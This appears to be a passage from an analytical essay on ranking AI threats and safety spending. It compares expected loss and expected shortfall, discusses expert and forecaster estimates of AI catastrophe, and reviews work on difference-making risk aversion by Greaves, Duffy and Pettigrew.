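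The question's wording may also have raised the estimates. Experts were asked about the level of harm over five years, with no mention of single events, so they could reasonably add up many small losses. At least one did, putting the cost of biased AI decisions at more than $2 billion a year. By the central estimate that Anterola and colleagues cite, the total would reach the catastrophic level without any single disaster if AI caused just 4% of cybercrime damage over five years.

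Another expert asked whether "harm" meant all the damage or only the damage beyond what would have happened without AI. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The harm looks smaller if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients might not have received. Experts who chose different baselines would have given different answers even if they expected the same events.

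The choice of experts could push the estimates up as well. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that experts may worry most about their own fields. Of the 826 people invited through channels the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

Averages can hide sharp disagreement, and Saeri and colleagues found the most disagreement about catastrophic outcomes. If a fifth of the panel had given misalignment an 81% chance and everyone else 1%, the average would still be 17%. Logarithmic pooling of those hypothetical answers would give about 3%.

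That is a large reduction, but 3% is still far above the 0.24% crossover. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. Even if the panel's figure for misalignment were ten times too high, the corrected figure of 1.7% would be above every crossover in the first table. These doubts are a good reason not to quote 17% as a forecast, but a weaker reason to rank misalignment below exploits, provided the catastrophe would cost $10,000 billion.

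### Forecasting tournaments

Saeri and colleagues report much lower estimates from forecasting tournaments, ranging from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. They attribute the difference partly to definitions, because the threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths in one tournament, published by Karger and colleagues in 2023, and 1 million in the Delphi study.

The tournament range includes the crossovers for both expected loss and expected shortfall. At 0.01%, the running example's exploits rank first on both measures, and misalignment ranks first only under the square root. At 0.35%, misalignment ranks first on all three.

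But it is inconsistent to combine a probability for 800 million deaths with a loss of $10,000 billion, which is only $12,500 per death. At $1 million per death, the catastrophe would cost $800,000 billion. Even at a probability of 0.01%, the expected loss would be $80 billion, so misalignment would rank above exploits on all three measures. However, the tournaments estimated the risk from AI as a whole. If misalignment accounted for less than 30% of that risk, exploits would still rank first by expected loss at the low end of the range.

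A heavy tail could explain much of the gap between the two sets of estimates. If the Delphi panel's 17% refers only to deaths, and deaths follow a Pareto distribution, a tail index of about 0.6 would turn a 17% chance of more than 1 million deaths into a 0.35% chance of more than 800 million. An index of about 1.1 would turn it into 0.01%. These indices are close to those Chen and Wang collected for cyber losses and earthquakes. The comparison is rough, because the Delphi study also covered financial and political catastrophes, but it shows that the two groups may disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

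In the same tournament, the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.2% for every five years, just below the crossover for expected loss in the running example, which assumes a loss of $10,000 billion. If extinction is instead valued at $1 million per person, a 0.2% chance has an expected loss of $16,000 billion.

More recent forecasts cover a much milder event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate forecasts) said 70%, and the public said 35%.

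If the risk were constant, the experts' 62% would imply about an 18% chance in any five years, and the superforecasters' 70% would imply about 22%. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of catastrophe over five years, even though its threshold for deaths was much higher than the newer question's and its threshold for money was the same. If the risk grows over time, less of the 62% falls before 2030, and the gap between the experts' five-year figure and the panel's is larger. The Delphi figures therefore look high for single events, though the panel may have counted accumulated losses and political harms that the newer question leaves out.

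Saeri and colleagues cite research in which experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. In the 2026 survey, which used a threshold of 50 deaths, the superforecasters gave the higher probability. The two groups may therefore agree that AI will probably cause a serious accident or attack and disagree mainly about how much worse the harm could get. The survey question can't settle that disagreement, and misalignment's rank by expected loss depends on it.

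## Ranking threats or ranking efforts to reduce them

People often rank threats to decide where to spend money. Saeri and colleagues cite the advice in the international standard ISO 31000 that organisations rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. In the running example, exploits would get about 71% of the budget under this rule, but 13% if the budget were divided in proportion to expected shortfall at 97.5%.

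Either split could waste money, because neither is based on what the money would achieve. The largest threat may be very hard to reduce, while a smaller one may have a cheap fix that nobody has paid for.

### The value of the next dollar

Let T be the total loss from all threats, and let T′ be the total if someone carries out a programme that costs c. The programme lowers risk per dollar by

(ρ(T) − ρ(T′)) / c.

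The *marginal reduction* is the limit of this ratio as c approaches zero. If the measure satisfies translation invariance, the cost counts as a sure loss of c, so a programme is worth buying when the ratio is above 1.

Suppose that exploits and misalignment are independent, which gives them a total expected shortfall of $458.6 billion at 97.5%. A government can choose among three invented programmes:

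| Programme | Cost | Fall in expected loss | Fall in total expected shortfall | Fall in shortfall per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch: cuts the worst exploit loss from $60 billion to $40 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.30 |
| Safety research: cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.09% | $4 billion | $1 billion | $39.9 billion | $10.00 |
| Filter: cuts the usual exploit loss from $20 billion to $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.40 |

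Measured by expected shortfall, misalignment is by far the larger threat, but the patch lowers total risk almost twice as much per dollar as safety research does. Safety research would rank first only if it cost less than about $2.1 billion.

The choice of measure still matters. If we use expected loss, the filter is the best buy, and safety research isn't worth its cost because each dollar spent on it prevents only 25 cents of expected loss. Switching to expected shortfall makes safety research worth ten times its cost, and the filter is no longer worth buying.

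Ranking by reduction per dollar works best when programmes can be scaled up or down. If the government has exactly $4 billion and can buy the patch only once, safety research lowers expected shortfall by more than the patch and the filter together.

### Each threat's contribution to the total

Banks have a related problem when they divide a total capital requirement among trading desks. A common solution is to calculate *Euler contributions*. A threat's contribution is the rate at which the total score rises as all of that threat's losses grow by the same small proportion:

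Cᵢ = the limit of (ρ(T + hLᵢ) − ρ(T)) / h as h approaches zero.

If the measure satisfies positive homogeneity and these limits exist, a theorem of Leonhard Euler implies that the contributions add up to the total score. For expected shortfall, a threat's contribution is its average loss in the 2.5% of cases where the combined loss from all threats is highest.

Misalignment contributes $400 billion and exploits contribute $58.6 billion. Exploits contribute slightly less than their separate score of $60 billion because a misalignment catastrophe usually happens in a period when exploits cost only $20 billion.

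Cutting all misalignment losses by 1% would therefore lower the total by $4 billion, while the same percentage cut in exploit losses would lower it by about $0.6 billion. The exploit cut is the better use of money only if it costs less than about a seventh as much as the misalignment cut.

A common cause can change these figures. Suppose that two AI models each account for half of the exploit losses. Each model's losses are usually $10 billion, with a 10% chance of $30 billion. If the models share a flaw, their bad outcomes coincide, as in the running example. If their flaws are independent, both bad outcomes occur only 1% of the time, and the contribution from exploits falls to $47.4 billion. The expected loss from exploits is $24 billion in both cases.

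The value of the patch also depends on whether the two models share a flaw. Suppose the patch prevents the bad outcome in one of them. It lowers total expected shortfall by $19.3 billion if the flaw is shared, but by only $8.1 billion if the flaws are independent. In the second case, safety research becomes the better buy because it lowers expected shortfall by about $10 per dollar spent.

A common cause can also link the two threats. Suppose a misalignment catastrophe can happen only after attackers compromise a widely used model, and the same compromise raises exploit losses to $60 billion. Misalignment then contributes $400 billion and exploits $60 billion. A security programme that halved the chance of a compromise would also halve the chance of catastrophe, lowering the total from $460 billion to $260 billion. An official who looked only at the contribution from exploits would think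 security work could save at most $60 billion.

### Bad outcomes and wasted efforts

Risk-averse funders of safety work may want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, or to avoid spending money that achieves nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call the second attitude *difference-making risk aversion*.

In one example, a donor named Evie has $1,000 and believes that reducing the risk of extinction does the most good in expectation. The chance that her donation prevents extinction might be one in a trillion trillion, so she is tempted to fund a health charity instead. The common explanation that she is being cautious works only if she is cautious about how much difference her own donation makes, because caution about the state of the world may strengthen the case for preventing a catastrophe.

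The difference can be very large even for a government. Suppose one programme is certain to prevent $2 billion of exploit losses. Another lowers the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.08%, so it has a 0.02% chance of preventing a $10,000 billion loss. Both prevent $2 billion in expectation. Buchak's risk-weighted rule, with r(p) = p², can apply either to the world's total loss or to the loss each programme prevents:

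| How the programmes are valued | Exploit programme | Misalignment programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss prevented | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Fall in the world's risk-weighted loss | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Fall in the world's expected shortfall, 97.5% | $2 billion | $79.7 billion |
| Risk-weighted value of the loss prevented | $2 billion | $400,000 |

Aversion to bad outcomes doubles the value of the misalignment programme under Buchak's rule and raises it about fortyfold under expected shortfall. Aversion to having made no difference divides the value by 5,000. Someone who hated paying for nothing would likewise not buy fire insurance, even if they were terrified of fire, because most policyholders never make a claim.

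The gap widens if a programme could also make things worse. Suppose the misalignment programme has a 0.03% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing one. The chance of catastrophe still falls to 0.08%, but the programme's risk-weighted value as a difference is now about minus $2 billion, which is worse than doing nothing. *Better difference-making views* argues that risk aversion about the difference one makes could generally favour inaction, because almost any programme might backfire.

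The same split appears when the probabilities are unknown. If the chance of catastrophe is between 0.01% and 1%, and the misalignment programme would cut it by a fifth, the programme would prevent an expected loss of between $0.2 billion and $20 billion. The exploit programme's certain $2 billion is better if we judge programmes by the least they might achieve. But if we apply the worst-case rule to the world's losses, the misalignment programme is better, because it lowers the worst-case expected loss from $100 billion to $80 billion.

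### Should anyone care about their own difference?

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with pure benevolence. One of their examples, adapted here to losses, has two programmes whose results depend on a coin toss:

| | Loss if heads | Loss if tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No programme | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Programme A | $10 billion | $20 billion |
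| Programme B | $20 billion | $8 billion |

Programme A is certain to prevent $10 billion of losses, while B has an even chance of preventing nothing or $22 billion. With r(p) = p² applied to the loss prevented, A scores $10 billion and B scores $5.5 billion. Yet A leaves the world with an even chance of losing $10 billion or $20 billion, and B with an even chance of losing $8 billion or $20 billion. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cares only about the world's losses should choose B.

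The problem also arises in groups. In another example, two people each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. If both people dislike the risk of achieving nothing, they choose the safe projects, and together they save four lives and cause some harm. The two risky projects would have saved four lives without the harm.

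Safety research could have this structure if several organisations each fund a different approach and only one approach will work. The group would then succeed even though each organisation would probably fail. An organisation that insists on a good chance of succeeding by itself may therefore weaken the whole effort.

Greaves and colleagues don't say that caring about one's own difference is always wrong, and they suggest that it may come from a desire for a meaningful life. A defender could add that people can estimate the effects of their own actions more easily than the state of the whole world. This defence is reasonable for a private donor but weak for a government, because the public benefits equally whichever agency prevents a loss.

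In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) rejects both kinds of risk aversion when the welfare of others is at stake and favours maximizing expected welfare. On that view, the two $2 billion programmes are equally good if every dollar of loss matters equally.

### What Rethink Priorities found

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 Rethink Priorities report by Laura Duffy, compared charitable projects under several kinds of risk aversion. The projects included a "risky" and a "conservative" type of work on existential risk. The risky type had a higher expected value but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

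Duffy scored each project by the order of magnitude of its benefit per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and a negative score means that the project is worse than doing nothing. The units vary between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable. These are some of the results for moderate risk aversion:

| Project | Expected value | Aversion to bad outcomes | Aversion to bad outcomes and strong ambiguity aversion | Difference-making risk aversion |
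| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk, risky | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Existential risk, conservative | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The existential-risk rows assume that a success would matter for 10,000 to 100,000 years. If it mattered for only 100 to 1,000 years, the risky project's expected-value score would fall from 5 to 3, the same as the hen campaigns' score.

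Even mild difference-making risk aversion rules these projects out. Suppose someone can save 10 people for certain or gamble on saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person would gamble if the chance of success was above 1%. Duffy found that someone who required at least 3% would not fund any of the existential-risk projects in the study. If r is a power function, a 3% threshold corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3, well below the 2 used in the example above.

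Aversion to bad outcomes did not increase the lead of existential-risk work over the hen campaigns. The model's bad outcomes included immense suffering among hens and shrimp as well as the loss of humanity's future, so aversion added weight to animal welfare too. In the running example, this kind of aversion gives more weight to misalignment because its catastrophe is the only very bad outcome.

Duffy describes many of the models' inputs as guesses. The models leave out diminishing returns, so they apply only to small donations, and they cover existential risk in general. They are better evidence about how much the type of risk aversion matters than about the value of any particular misalignment programme. Rethink Priorities later planned to compare projects under several decision theories because it found no decisive argument for any one of them.

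### Can risk aversion count against preventing extinction?

Extinction can look like the safer option to someone who gives extra weight to the chance of a long, miserable future. Pettigrew develops this argument with a choice between two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount through peaceful means.

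In the model, a long happy future has a 1 in 100,000 chance and is worth 10¹⁹ years of extremely happy life, while a long miserable one has a 1 in 10 million chance and is worth minus 10¹⁹. Lowering the risk of extinction raises the chance of every future without extinction by the same proportion, so the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

The order reverses for someone who uses Buchak's rule with an exponent of 1.5, which represents moderate caution: a person would rather have 36 units of something good for certain than a 50% chance of 100. The rule then gives the happy future a weight of about 1 in 32 million and the miserable one about 1 in 7 million. The Quiet End Foundation ranks higher because it makes the miserable future less likely.

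This result depends heavily on the assumed chance of the miserable future. If that chance were 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the Happy Future Fund would rank first at the same exponent. Pettigrew found that the result held for any probability of extinction but reversed at this exponent if the happy future was worth more than 2.5 times as much as assumed. Nobody has enough evidence to estimate these figures that precisely.

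*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* gives a second reply, which is that whatever one's attitude to risk, reducing the chance of misery by a given amount is better if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. The paper adds that real attempts to hasten extinction would probably not be peaceful and could make a miserable future more likely.

In Pettigrew's model, the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of misery by only about one in a trillion. A misalignment programme that prevented extinction and also reduced the chance of AI-caused misery by more than that would be better than doing nothing at any level of risk aversion. Pettigrew answers that the Quiet End Foundation could also spend some of its money on improving the future. When both charities did so, a small improvement was enough to rank the Happy Future Fund above the Quiet End Foundation at an exponent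 of 1.5, but even a large improvement was not enough at an exponent of 2.

Like Buchak, Pettigrew thinks that people should choose cautiously for others. Suppose a lead climber has to decide whether a roped group should continue up a dangerous slope, and some members would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to the most risk-averse people affected. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the case better. Pettigrew's principle is also hard to extend to future people, because today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be.

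In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew answers Mogensen's objection to adding up harm before applying a risk attitude, and accepts that doing so can override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose a safe option gives two people 2 units each, while a gamble gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other, with each equally likely to get the 5. Both people are cautious and prefer the safe option, but the gamble always has the higher total, so adding first favors the gamble. Pettigrew replies that a decision-maker must justify to them the probabilities and risk attitude used, but not necessarily the final choice. This reply keeps the theory consistent but weakens the appeal to respect that made the principle attractive.

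Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction and is undecided about what the argument shows. Some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject the theory of value behind it. For ranking efforts to reduce AI threats, the argument gives a good reason to ask whether a programme makes terrible futures more or less likely, as well as whether it prevents extinction.

### What the Delphi study's mitigation figures measure

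In the Delphi study, misalignment and environmental harm each had an estimated chance of catastrophe of about 17% without mitigation. Practical mitigations lowered the estimate for misalignment to 9%, clearly below that for environmental harm. Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

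The 8-point fall doesn't measure cost-effectiveness because it leaves out the cost of the mitigations. If every catastrophe cost $1,000 billion, the fall would prevent $80 billion of expected loss, which would be an excellent return on $10 billion of spending but a poor one on $200 billion. Mitigating a risk that fell by only one point could still be a better use of money if it cost less than an eighth as much.

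The figure also compares a world with a whole package of mitigations to a world without it, so it doesn't show how much the first or last dollar spent reduces risk. The cheapest measures might account for most of the 8 points, in which case further spending on the same package would reduce risk only slightly. Ranking efforts would require a future survey in which experts estimate how much each risk would fall for a stated amount of additional spending.
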